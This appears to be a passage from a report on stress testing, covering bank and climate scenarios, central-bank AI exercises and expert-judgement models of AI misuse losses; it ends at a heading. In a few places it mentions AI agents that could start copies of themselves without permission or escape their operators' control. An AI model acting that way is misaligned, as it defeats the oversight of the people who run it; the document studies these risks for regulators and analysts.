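The Federal Reserve's scenarios had no direct consequences for any company, but a stress test set how much capital Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to hold. The two companies owned or guaranteed a large share of American mortgages. Both were still passing the test shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. The Treasury eventually put more than $180 billion into them.

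Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examined the part of the test that predicted losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. They found two faults that each led to a large underestimate of losses. The regulator left the model and its estimated parameters unchanged for as long as the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing quickly, and the scenario's fall in house prices was too small.

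The scenario looked severe when the regulator wrote it. By law, the regulator had to use the worst regional losses on record, and it chose those from a 1980s bust in four southern states. House prices later fell across most of the country at once. This is the Lucretius problem Carpenter and colleagues describe, in which people take the worst event on record as the worst possible.

The first fault, an outdated model, may be the more useful warning for AI. Even with a harsher scenario, the old model would have given the wrong number of defaults for a given fall in house prices, because the loans and borrowers had changed. AI systems change much faster than mortgages. A stress test based on how people misused one year's models could be out of date the next, even if its scenario is extreme.

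### The 2009 test of American banks

Supervisors usually cite the early 2009 stress test as their main success. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated losses at the 19 largest American bank holding companies and published each company's results. They told ten of the companies to raise a combined $75 billion in additional capital. Investors supplied much of it, and confidence in the banks began to return.

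The regulators wrote their adverse scenario in the middle of the crisis, so it did not require much foresight. Even so, unemployment averaged 9.3 percent in 2009, above the scenario's 8.9 percent. In 2010 it averaged 9.6 percent, below the scenario's 10.3 percent.

The test seems to have helped because it gave investors comparable figures for all the banks, when they had not known which ones were in trouble, and because the Treasury had promised to supply any capital that private investors would not. Neither reason had much to do with predicting the economy. The content of the scenario did matter to some extent, since a mild or badly chosen scenario might have failed to convince anyone. Nobody can tell how much of the recovery came from the test and how much from the promise.

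An AI regulator could copy the published comparison if companies agreed on what to measure. The promise would be harder to copy, because no government can offer to replace whatever an AI catastrophe destroys.

### Interest rates and the failures of 2023

A severe scenario can still miss a risk if it moves a key variable in the wrong direction. Silicon Valley Bank held long-dated bonds and relied on depositors who could withdraw their money at any time. When interest rates rose, the bonds lost value, and in March 2023 depositors rushed to withdraw. Informa Connect argues that the Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test could not detect a repeat of this failure, because interest rates fall in its recession scenario.

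An invented example shows how much the direction of a rate change matters. A bank has capital equal to 8 percent of its assets, and half of those assets are bonds that lose about 6 percent of their value for each percentage point that rates rise and gain as much for each point that they fall.

| Change in interest rates | Gain or loss on the bonds, as a share of total assets | Capital left, before other losses |
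|---|---|---|
| Fall of 2 points | +6% | 14% |
| Rise of 2 points | −6% | 2% |
| Rise of 3 points | −9% | None |

If a recession scenario with falling rates caused loan losses of 5 percent of assets, this bank would end with more capital than it started with. A harsher recession with a larger fall in rates could make the bank look even safer. The example uses market prices for bonds, as depositors effectively do once they start to worry, although accounting rules often let banks record bonds at cost.

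Before the 2023 bank failures, the Federal Reserve's main stress-test scenarios also left out rising interest rates. Short-term rates stayed near zero in the 2022 scenario and fell to near zero in the 2023 one. A different scenario would not have exposed Silicon Valley Bank's problems, though, because the bank had grown quickly and would not have entered the regular test until 2024.

Silicon Valley Bank's own simulations had shown its interest-rate risk before it failed. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that the bank had exceeded its internal limits on that risk. In 2022 its managers, who disliked the results, weakened the model by changing an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in place. This made the measured risk smaller without changing the bonds or the deposits.

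Informa Connect describes a milder case, the 2026 test of large banks, in which the scenario was harsher on paper than the previous year's but capital fell by the least since 2020, because projected revenue had risen for the third year in a row. Supervisors and readers tend to compare scenarios by their headline numbers. These cases suggest that an AI developer's stress test would need outside review of both the scenario and the assumptions used to estimate the harm it would cause, such as how quickly staff would notice an attack.

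### Tariffs and the Strait of Hormuz

A reverse stress test should be less vulnerable to a badly chosen scenario, because each bank looks for whatever would hurt it most. The ECB announced a reverse stress test of geopolitical risk on 12 December 2025 (Regulation Tomorrow, *ECB to conduct reverse geopolitical risk stress test*, 2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the ECB chose this kind of test because geopolitical risks are so unpredictable.

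Less than three months later, war in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil. *Crisis?* (Pielichata, 2026) reported that some banks had written mainly about tariffs. American tariff announcements had shaken markets the previous spring, so these banks were in effect preparing for a shock that had already happened.

The final report by ECB Banking Supervision found that about a quarter of the 110 banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including a closure of the strait, as one of the triggers in their scenario. This is an upper limit on the share that foresaw the crisis, because some of these banks may have written their scenarios after the strait had closed. FIS's *Supervisory stress testing expectations and impacts on European banks* notes that submissions were not due until the middle of 2026.

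It is also a harsh way to score the exercise. The ECB had asked each bank for the scenario most relevant to it, and a bank with few links to energy prices could reasonably choose something else. Many banks included military conflict or a disruption of energy supplies without necessarily naming this strait. The effect on a bank's loans to manufacturers is much the same whichever event stops the oil, so a scenario could miss the cause of a crisis and still cover most of its effects.

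The report contains more worrying findings than the missed strait:

- The size of the failure came from history. The ECB chose a fall of three percentage points in the capital ratio because past crises in European banking had typically caused a fall of 2.25 to 2.5 points. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target. The search was open-ended about causes, but most banks did not look for anything much worse than the past.
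- Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB points out that this could mean a bank is safe, or that its model does not respond enough to the scenario.
- Several banks lost a large part of their capital in the simulation without any serious strain on their cash. In past crises the two have usually gone together, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank.
- Many banks planned the same rescue. Fifty-nine percent would cut or suspend dividends, and 40 percent would sell loans or other assets, which is much harder when everyone is selling.

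The second finding applies directly to simulators of AI risk. If a simulator produces a catastrophe only after an absurdly large shock, the world may be safe, or the simulator may lack the mechanism that would cause the catastrophe. The modeller cannot tell which from the result alone. The problem of shared rescue plans could also arise with AI, because companies that plan to switch to a rival's model if their own supplier's fails could all turn to the same rival on the same day.

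### Resilience as the purpose

Supervisors reply to these criticisms that a stress test is not meant to predict. According to New Business Age's *ECB to probe banks' resistance to geopolitical risk in 2026*, the tests are supposed to ensure that banks have enough capital to absorb losses in a crisis. When announcing its results, ECB Banking Supervision said a reverse test emphasises how well banks can analyse the ways geopolitical risks might affect their business.

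The reply is reasonable for banks because capital absorbs losses whether they come from tariffs or an oil shock, so a bank that prepares for one can survive the other. A simple count of correct predictions would also be unfair, because policy responses can change the outcome. Adrian and colleagues observe that a central bank may reduce a risk by cutting interest rates in response to it. A supervisor who makes banks raise capital could likewise prevent the failures in the scenario.

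But the reply makes stress tests hard to criticise unless someone says what resilience would look like. Good results are ambiguous, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also had them before the 2008 crisis. In the European test of 2025, banks lost a hypothetical €547 billion, and their capital ratios fell by 3.7 percentage points, the smallest drop since 2014. Funcas (2025) attributes most of this result to higher profits, but says it also raises the question of whether the tests capture new risks.

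Better evidence would come from a crisis that differs from the scenario. If the tests build general resilience, banks that took part should lose less or keep lending more than similar banks that did not. Supervisors usually test banks above a certain size, so researchers could compare banks just above that size with banks just below it. They would have to separate the effect of the scenario exercise from that of the extra capital that often comes with it, since a flat increase in capital requirements might have worked as well. They would also need to show that the tested banks had not received more help from governments.

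The Hormuz crisis allows a more specific comparison, because the ECB knows which banks wrote scenarios about energy and which wrote about tariffs. If the tariff group coped just as well after adjusting for exposure to energy prices, the choice of scenario mattered less than the work of building one, but if it coped worse, the content mattered too. The comparison would have to exclude scenarios written after late February.

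The resilience argument is initially weaker for AI. As Nagaraj and Lee argue, AI agents have no equivalent of capital, and a defence against one harm may do nothing against another. Filters that stop a model from explaining how to make a pathogen would not help if the model copied itself to outside servers. Other preparations are more general, such as having staff who can shut a system down quickly or a tested way to warn other companies. To measure how general they are, an AI regulator could have some organisations rehearse one scenario, then give both them and a group that had not rehearsed an unannounced drill based on a different scenario. The regulator would then compare how long each group took to contain the problem.

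## Official scenarios for climate and AI, where history is a poor guide

Bank supervisors can start from past crises when they write a scenario. Climate change and advanced AI have no close precedent, so authorities have to build scenarios from theory, expert judgement and data from milder conditions. Central banks have published climate scenarios since 2020, and other researchers have found serious problems in them. Most of their AI exercises date from 2026.

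### How warming becomes an economic loss

The Network for Greening the Financial System is a group of central banks and supervisors founded in 2017. Its staff and academic partners start each scenario with an assumption about policy, for example that governments keep today's climate policies and add no new ones. Models of the energy system turn this into emissions, and a simplified climate model turns the emissions into a temperature path. A damage function, a formula linking temperature to lost output, then gives the economic cost. A macroeconomic model estimates how that cost affects inflation, interest rates and unemployment.

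The damage function largely determines the estimated physical harm. Versions of the scenarios up to 2023 used one that Matthias Kalkuhl and Leonie Wenz estimated in 2020 from temperature and output in more than 1,500 regions. They found that about 3.5 degrees of warming would lower world output by 7 to 14 percent by 2100.

| Version | Loss of world output under current policies | Damage function |
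|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Up to 13% by 2100 | Kalkuhl and Wenz |
| November 2023 | Around 5% by 2050 | Kalkuhl and Wenz |
| November 2024 | Around 15% by 2050 and 30% by 2100 | Kotz and co-authors |

Most of the rise from 5 to 15 percent for the same year came from replacing the formula, rather than from a worsening climate outlook in the twelve months between versions. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the versions also differ in warming paths and in which climate outcomes they emphasise.

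### The charge that the scenarios are too mild

*The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios* (2023), by Sandy Trust and three co-authors from the actuarial profession and the University of Exeter, argued that the scenarios used in finance systematically understate climate risk. Some financial firms had reported that a "hot-house world" would barely affect them, which the authors found implausible.

They gave two main reasons. First, the models left out tipping points, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or a major ocean current, and knock-on effects like mass migration and conflict. Second, the damage functions were based on past weather. Researchers can learn how heat affects harvests and working hours from a region that is one degree warmer than usual for a year, but they can learn little from it about a planet that is permanently three degrees warmer.

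An omission like this can hide most of the risk of a very large loss while barely changing the average. Suppose a damage function puts the loss from 3 degrees of warming at 6 percent of output, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance of a loss above 15 percent is then about 1 in 300,000. If there is also a 10 percent chance that the warming sets off a tipping point, with a further loss of 20 percent of output, the average loss rises only from 6 to 8 percent, but the chance of losing more than 15 percent rises to about 1 in 10.

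The Network replied that its scenarios are neither forecasts nor worst cases. It acknowledged that they only partly cover physical risk, and in January 2024 it published guidance on where users need to adapt them. It had added cyclones and floods to the scenarios in 2022, and droughts and heatwaves in 2023.

This is a fair account of what the scenarios are for, but it leaves the hardest part to the users. A small bank is unlikely to have anyone who can model the loss of an ocean current. If many banks use the published numbers unchanged, their results will be easy to compare but will all have the same omission.

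### A harsher formula and its retraction

In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published much larger estimates in *The economic commitment of climate change*. They concluded that past emissions and the inertia of the economy had already committed the world to an income loss of about 19 percent by mid-century, with a likely range of 11 to 29 percent. The Network adopted their damage function within seven months.

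Much of the difference from earlier work came from Kotz and co-authors letting the effects of warming build up over several years. If an extra degree of warming lowers output by 1 percent in the year it arrives and does no further damage, the loss is 1 percent. If it lowers output by another 1 percent in each of the next eight years, the loss reaches about 8.6 percent. Kotz and co-authors also included changes in rainfall and in day-to-day temperature.

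In August 2025 Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the result depended heavily on faulty economic data from Uzbekistan. Excluding Uzbekistan lowered the estimated loss by mid-century from 19 to about 6 percent, and the loss by 2100 under high emissions from 62 to 23 percent. Christof Schötz separately pointed out that the published range was too narrow, because neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together and so provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

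Kotz and co-authors corrected the Uzbek data, changed their method and arrived at 17 percent, with a range of 6 to 31 percent. They judged the changes too large for an ordinary correction and retracted the paper in December 2025. By then central banks had been using the higher loss estimates for about a year.

The retraction does not show that the milder formula was right. The new central estimate is close to the old one, and the critics' figure of 6 percent also comes from past weather. The harsher formula raised the numbers but still left out tipping points, since it was fitted to the same kind of data. The higher numbers made the scenarios look more prudent and probably made users less likely to question them.

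Bearpark and colleagues' check takes little work, and someone building a simulator of AI progress could repeat it by leaving out one benchmark, one company or one expert at a time. Because the records for AI are so short, a large change in the result would not be surprising.

### AI as part of a recession

The Bank of England's stress test of private markets, meaning investment and lending outside public exchanges, includes AI in its scenario. In the scenario's first year, investors expect AI to disrupt software companies and mark down those with weak protection from competitors. Meanwhile, expensive energy and scarce hardware raise the cost of using AI and slow the development of new models. The gains from AI then arrive more slowly than people had hoped, which contributes to a weak recovery. UK output grows by only 0.7 percent a year from the third year to the fifth.

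AI therefore falls short of expectations in this scenario, although it still threatens software companies. Testing what happens when AI improves faster than expected would require a different scenario. The same problem arose with interest rates, because scenarios in which rates fell could not show the danger of a rise.

The published figures for each sector also barely reflect the AI element. UK technology companies lose 20 percent of their revenue and half their share value over two years. Financial companies suffer the same falls, and the Bank gives both sectors the same revenue path for all five years.

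Bank staff wrote the scenario with guidance from two policy committees and feedback from the participating firms. Although the shock was of a new kind, they judged its severity partly by comparing it with past crises and earlier stress tests. UK output falls by 4 percent, which is less than in the episodes they used for comparison, but it recovers more slowly. Share prices fall further than in the historical episodes.

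The Bank of England gave the 46 participants around 200 fixed paths for economic and financial variables, so anything unexpected has to come from the participants' responses. They report what they would do, the Bank shows them the combined effect of their answers, and they can then change their plans. If twenty firms all intend to sell the same type of loan, for instance, they can account for the lack of buyers in the second round. This is a sensible way to find a mechanism that nobody wrote into the scenario, and an AI regulator could use it to check whether companies' emergency plans conflict.

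The Bank is testing whether the firms' reactions would amplify the shock and leave businesses short of finance, not whether any single institution would survive. The final report is due in 2027.

AI could play a larger part in the Bank of England's next system-wide exercise. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one of the options, though the Bank had not yet decided. Officials were worried about overvalued AI shares, weak cyber defences, and trading agents that react to a shock in similar ways and make it worse. The Bank had also told members of Parliament that it was working with other central banks to test this herding, according to MPA's *Bank of England to stress test AI risk to UK's financial system*.

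A fall in AI shares would fit easily into the current format as another set of fixed paths, but herding would be harder to include because prices would have to respond to what the agents do.

### The operational test planned for 2027

The Bank has made a firmer commitment in its operational resilience tests, which examine whether payments and other vital services keep working. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reported that the 2027 test will include a scenario involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It will assess how firms and the wider sector respond to a disruption and restore services. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

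The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the test as voluntary and exploratory. The 2022 test covered corrupted data in a retail payment system, and the 2026 test covers the failure of a cloud provider. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee used the 2022 results to revise its impact tolerance, the limit on how much disruption to payments and settlement it considers acceptable. Such a limit gives an operational test something close to a pass mark, which the private-markets exercise lacks.

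The July 2026 edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* describes a mechanism that such a scenario could use. By 22 May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and the company had reported 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times the usual number. Firms have to test and install the resulting updates much faster than before, and each update can itself cause an outage.

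For example, suppose each update has a 1 in 1,000 chance of interrupting an important service. A firm that installs 20 a month has about a 2 percent chance of an interruption that month. If it installs 400, the chance is 33 percent, even if nobody attacks. If many firms install the same faulty update, they will fail together. A scenario writer who thought only about hackers would miss both risks.

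The Bank is cautious about what AI could do on its own. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests up to July, the strongest models completed simulated attacks on small company networks, but nobody was defending those networks. The Bank also cites METR, which found that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, though not robustly. It calls fully autonomous self-improvement "unproven" but warns firms not to assume these limits will last, because progress has been faster than many experts expected.

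The November edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) discusses control more directly than the Bank had earlier, citing recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. The 2027 scenario will approach the subject through disrupted services, which is the part a financial regulator can act on. A separate exercise in December 2026 has the authorities rehearse how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. This exercise comes closer to measuring response time than any test of capital would.

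### What the European Central Bank has examined

The November edition of the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats AI mainly as a risk to markets. Current share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations, and they could fall if companies adopt AI more slowly or in different ways than investors expect. Euro area banks have little direct exposure to such a fall, but they are closely linked to investment funds and other non-banks that are directly exposed.

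Weistroffer's article in the same edition, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), draws on surveys, evidence from banks and funds, and a new indicator of companies' exposure to AI, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). It finds that institutions can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks, because they rely on the same few providers of models and cloud services. For example, the failure of one provider could disrupt both a bank that uses AI to detect fraud and a fund that uses it to choose shares.

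This analysis identifies how trouble could spread but does not impose a scenario or simulate the losses. In its July report, the Bank of England says financial firms may have to change their stress-test assumptions about which prices fall together as technology companies and electricity suppliers become more dependent on one another. Correlations from before the AI boom would make a portfolio containing both look more diversified than it is.

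The ECB did publish loss estimates in May for a severe shock to private credit. *AI Investment Boom Could Heighten Financial Risks in the Eurozone*, in Asia Business Daily, reports losses of 5 to 6 percent of total assets for pension funds and about 4 percent for insurers. Banks lose much less because private credit funds have to repay them before other investors. The ECB warned that spillovers to wider markets could be larger than these direct losses. Fading hopes for AI could cause such a shock, but the estimates would be much the same if something else caused it.

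Eurosystem researchers have also simulated AI agents in financial markets. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* reports that some agents trained by trial and error acted together in ways that resembled a bank run, partly because bad outcomes had taught them to avoid risk. Agents based on language models coordinated less but were harder to predict. Most stress tests specify the bad outcome in advance, but here it arose from the agents' behaviour. The results depend on the type of agent, so it is worth finding out which types financial firms actually use.

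### A stress test that lowered the measured risk

A published "AI bubble" scenario shows how imposing a terrible future on a simulator can make the tail look thinner. In *Forward-Looking Stress Testing Under Macro Scenarios*, Vadrevu (2026) imagines that a bubble in AI shares bursts and governments then introduce strict regulation. American shares fall by 45 percent in a year, and six other share indices fall by 25 to 40 percent.

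Vadrevu builds each day's return from two parts:

$$r_t = L_t + N_t$$

$L_t$ is a steady downward trend that produces the chosen fall by day 252, the last trading day of the year. $N_t$ is random noise drawn from past returns. A statistical model estimates volatility from the resulting path, and Vadrevu combines that volatility with correlations from past crises to get the value-at-risk for the final day.

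| Scenario | Average fall across the seven indices | One-day value-at-risk |
|---|---|---|
| No stress | None | 2.58% |
| Climate disaster | 26% | 2.10% |
| AI bubble and regulation | 34% | 2.16% |
| War in West Asia | 36% | 2.22% |

All three disasters give a lower value-at-risk than the calculation without stress, though the comparison is rough because the unstressed figure is an average over several past periods. The scenarios had so little effect because the formula spreads the fall evenly over 252 days, so a 45 percent fall takes only about 0.18 percentage points off each day's return. Subtracting the same amount every day lowers the average return but doesn't change the volatility. One-day value-at-risk depends mostly on volatility, which here came from the ordinary historical data used for the noise.

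Vadrevu calls the results conservative because the volatility model starts from a deliberately high estimate of noise, which should bias it towards higher volatility. But that estimate is the variance of the stressed returns, which the steady trend hardly changes. The calculations were numerically stable in all 21 combinations of index and scenario, but a stable calculation can still produce too low a figure. Vadrevu notes that banks must hold capital against the larger of the normal and stressed figures. On these numbers the normal figure is larger, so none of the scenarios would make a bank hold more capital.

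Measuring the loss over the whole year would have given a very different result, because the average index falls by a third. An AI simulator could fail in the same way if experts specified a catastrophe at the end of five years, the modeller spread it evenly over time, and the user looked at the risk in a single month.

### Government scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science took a broader view in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2023), which it developed with outside experts. It varied five things: how capable AI becomes, who controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The result was five futures:

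- **Unpredictable advanced AI.** Developers release highly capable open models, and both misuse and accidents cause serious harm.
- **AI disrupts the workforce.** Companies automate quickly, and unemployment leads to a public backlash.
- **AI "Wild West".** Many groups have moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle to deal with the resulting crime and disinformation.
- **Advanced AI on a knife edge.** A system becomes so general that nobody can properly evaluate whether it is safe.
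- **AI disappoints.** Progress slows, and companies find few profitable uses.

These five scenarios cover much more of catastrophic AI risk than the central banks' exercises do. They also include both fast and slow progress, so they avoid the one-sidedness of the private-markets scenario. But unlike AI 2027, they contain almost nothing a modeller could use as an anchor. They were meant to help officials discuss policy, and have no probabilities attached. A set of five can also seem to cover everything, though a different choice of five factors would have produced different scenarios.

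### The exercises compared

| Exercise | Shock | Who specified it | Simulated paths? | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England, private markets | Recession with AI setbacks | Bank staff, with feedback from firms | No, about 200 fixed paths | Firms' reactions amplify the shock or cut off finance |
| Bank of England, next system-wide exercise | AI turmoil, as one option | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
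| Bank of England, 2027 resilience test | Disruption involving frontier AI | The Bank | Earlier tests used set scenarios | Disruption that threatens financial stability |
| UK authorities, December 2026 | Several AI-related incidents at once | The authorities | No, a rehearsal | No numerical threshold |
| ECB, May 2026 | Severe fall in private credit | ECB staff | Losses from one specified shock | No threshold, only losses as a share of assets |
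| ECB, November 2026 | Disappointment over AI, or failure of a shared provider | ECB staff | No | No threshold |
| Eurosystem simulations | Stress in an artificial market | Researchers | Yes, with AI agents | Behaviour like a bank run |
| Vadrevu | Collapse in AI shares, then regulation | One researcher | Yes, a fixed trend with past noise | One-day loss on a portfolio |
| Government Office for Science | Five futures for 2030 | Officials and outside experts | No | No threshold |

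None of these exercises estimates the harm from a biological weapon built with AI's help, from AI systems that spread beyond their operators' control, or from a government or company that uses AI to control a population. None simulates automated research that speeds up AI progress. The government's futures describe dangers similar to some of these, but don't estimate or simulate them. The central banks' work includes cyberattacks and systemic failures, but only considers how they affect the financial system, so a failure of hospitals or the power grid would count mainly through its effect on banks and markets.

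Financial regulators have good reason to limit themselves in this way, since they have no authority over laboratories or power stations, but their methods could be useful to bodies that do. A government could take the "knife edge" story, give it dates and observable events, and send it to AI developers, cloud companies and emergency services. Each would report what it would do, see the others' answers, and respond again, as the 46 firms are doing for private markets.

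## Models of AI catastrophe built from expert judgement

A few research groups have started to estimate the probability of large-scale harm from AI, which none of the official exercises does. They ask experts about each step that leads to a particular harm and combine the answers by computer. Their models are the closest existing models to a conditioned simulator for AI harm.

These models take a level of AI capability as given and estimate a year's losses at that level. Unlike the doublings example, they have no paths for AI progress, so an analyst who wanted the chance of a large loss by 2030 would need a separate forecast of when AI reaches each level.

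### From single steps to a yearly loss

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the research organisation SaferAI starts from a scenario that names an attacker, a target and a type of attack. The expected yearly loss is the product of four quantities:

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

The researchers start with historical estimates of each quantity without AI, then ask experts how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could reliably solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder.

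Modest increases in several factors can multiply into a large increase in expected loss. Suppose 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs \$5 million. The expected loss is \$100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the success rate by half, and the attempts per group and the cost of each success by a fifth, the expected loss rises to \$324 million.

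The chance of success is itself a product, because an attack has several necessary steps. SaferAI represents them in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events affect the probability of which others:

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{i-1}, B)$$

Here $s_i$ means that the attacker succeeds at step $i$, and $B$ is the AI system's benchmark score. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeats the calculation many times with random inputs, so that the result reflects the experts' uncertainty. Each run picks one expert, draws every quantity from that expert's ranges and calculates the loss. Using one expert per run preserves some of the correlation between answers, since an expert who is pessimistic about one quantity may well be pessimistic about the others.

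### The estimates for cyber misuse

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this kind, covering attackers from amateurs to states. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part estimated the effect of AI in only one of the models. Even for that one model, each expert was asked for up to 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, each with a range and a written reason. The experts answered separately, discussed their answers in an online workshop, and then answered again.

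For the other eight models, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the experts. They gave it descriptions of five invented specialists and collected an estimate for each. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected yearly loss. Systems able to solve every task in the two chosen benchmarks raised it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

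The expected loss fell in the other two models, partly because the simulated experts assumed that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones the researchers had shown them for a world without AI. Part of the apparent improvement came from cutting off the long upper tail, which lowers the average.

In the one model that both groups estimated, simulated probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated answers were up to 70 percent lower. If three of the four quantities were each half their correct values, the expected loss would be an eighth of the correct figure. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk, in some places more than ten times larger, and their results had a heavier tail.

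Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. But the human experts became less certain as the AI in the question became more capable, which is reasonable for systems nobody had seen. The simulated experts showed no such pattern. A modeller who relies on them to save time may therefore assign too little probability to extreme outcomes from the most capable systems, where those estimates matter most.

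### Uncertainty about an average

The simulation's output describes uncertainty about the average yearly loss, although it looks like a forecast of yearly losses. Suppose everyone agrees that an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost \$100 billion. The average loss is then \$1 billion a year. Since nobody doubts this figure, SaferAI's method would produce a single spike at \$1 billion and show no chance of losing more than \$10 billion in a year, when the real chance is 1 percent.

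SaferAI's researchers ask experts for ranges around the mean, and Murray and colleagues say that people find it hard to judge intuitively how likely and how large extreme events are. Damage per attack probably has a fat tail, so rare disasters could make up much of the expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concludes that SaferAI's method is likely to underestimate total risk in such cases and recommends modelling the tail separately.

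SaferAI lists a second layer of simulation as a possible extension. The outer layer would draw the uncertain averages, as the method does now, and the inner layer would simulate whether an attack succeeds that year and what it costs. Without the inner layer, the method cannot give the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum, which is one of the claims it is supposed to support.

The inner layer would still need a suitable distribution for damage. For quantities like damage, SaferAI fits a curve with a lowest value $a$, a most likely value $m$, a highest value $b$ and an average of $(a+4m+b)/6$. If these values are \$1 million, \$2 million and \$11 million, the average is \$3.3 million and no attack can cost more than \$11 million. If one attack in a thousand cost \$10 billion, the true average would be about \$13 million, and an expert who thought only about ordinary attacks would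 miss three quarters of the expected damage.

### Borrowing a tail from something else

A modeller who has no data on the worst AI failures can borrow a distribution from a similar process. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts with a known distribution, such as the time conventional machines take to pick goods in a warehouse, and adds a small probability $\varepsilon$ of something much worse:

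$$F_{\text{AI}}(t) = (1-\varepsilon)F_{\text{known}}(t) + \varepsilon F_{\text{extreme}}(t)$$

Perrier tries this on an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods and delivering them. AI usually improves each stage but adds a small chance of serious failure. One version of the model links the stages through correlations, and another moves the business between normal operation, minor failure and major failure.

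| Use of AI | Correlations: 95% value-at-risk | Correlations: expected shortfall | Failure states: 95% value-at-risk | Failure states: expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 50.5 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Some stages | 37.8 | 44.8 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| All stages | 30.6 | 63.1 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

The two versions use different scales, so only the direction of change is comparable. Partial use of AI makes the business safer in one version and riskier in the other. In the version with correlations, full use of AI lowers value-at-risk by more than a quarter but raises expected shortfall by a quarter, so a manager who looked only at value-at-risk would approve the change.

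These tails are assumptions, and changing them can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of an extreme failure, and the resulting loss follows a Pareto distribution that starts at 10. With an exponent of 1.5, the chance of a loss above 1,000 is one in 50,000. With an exponent of 3, it is one in 50 million. Perrier recommends refitting the distribution as data arrive, but rare failures produce data slowly.

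A modeller can also borrow a tail distribution without noticing that it is too mild. Perrier's supposedly extreme forecasting errors average 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10. Only about one in 20 of the extreme errors is larger than 10.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. For each AI scenario, assessors choose broad bands of likelihood and severity instead of estimating precise tail probabilities. The top severity band is global catastrophe. Assessors can estimate likelihood by multiplying the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it does, and the chance that the misuse causes harm.

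If each of these three probabilities lies between 1 and 10 percent, their product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator couldn't use such a wide range to determine whether a system meets a limit of one in 100,000. But the range shows how uncertain the estimate is, and the separate severity band keeps catastrophes from being averaged with lesser harms.

### Routes that nobody modelled

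Estimating the tail of one scenario more accurately does not account for scenarios missing from the list. SaferAI's example categories of attackers, targets and attacks produce 560 combinations, and the cyber study modelled nine scenarios. The researchers favoured attacks that were common in the past. They accept that this biases the selection, but think new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary cybercrime but weak for catastrophes.

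Wisakanto and colleagues search more systematically by going through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it can access. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* says the drawback is that the number of scenarios could become overwhelming.

A model can also omit routes to disaster within a scenario. Modellers normally add a "leak" term to a Bayesian network to account for omitted routes, but SaferAI sets it to zero for simplicity. Suppose a disaster can happen by three independent routes, and a model includes two with a 1 percent chance each but omits one with a 5 percent chance. The model gives a total of 2.0 percent instead of the correct 6.9 percent.

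Experts don't reliably notice what is missing from a list of possible failures. In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed branches that had accounted for 39 percent of failures, that figure should have risen to 47 percent, but it rose to only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics did little better. Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category is a useful reminder that scenarios may be missing, but people may give it far too low a probability.

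The workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported did not settle how to deal with incomplete coverage of possible harm. Many current estimates may in effect be lower bounds because they include only part of that harm. A lower bound can help someone compare two safety measures, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough. There is also no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is sufficient.

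A partial list gives a lower bound only if its estimates are not too high. SaferAI's cyber models leave out new defences and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. Both choices could make the modelled losses too large.

### Steps that succeed together

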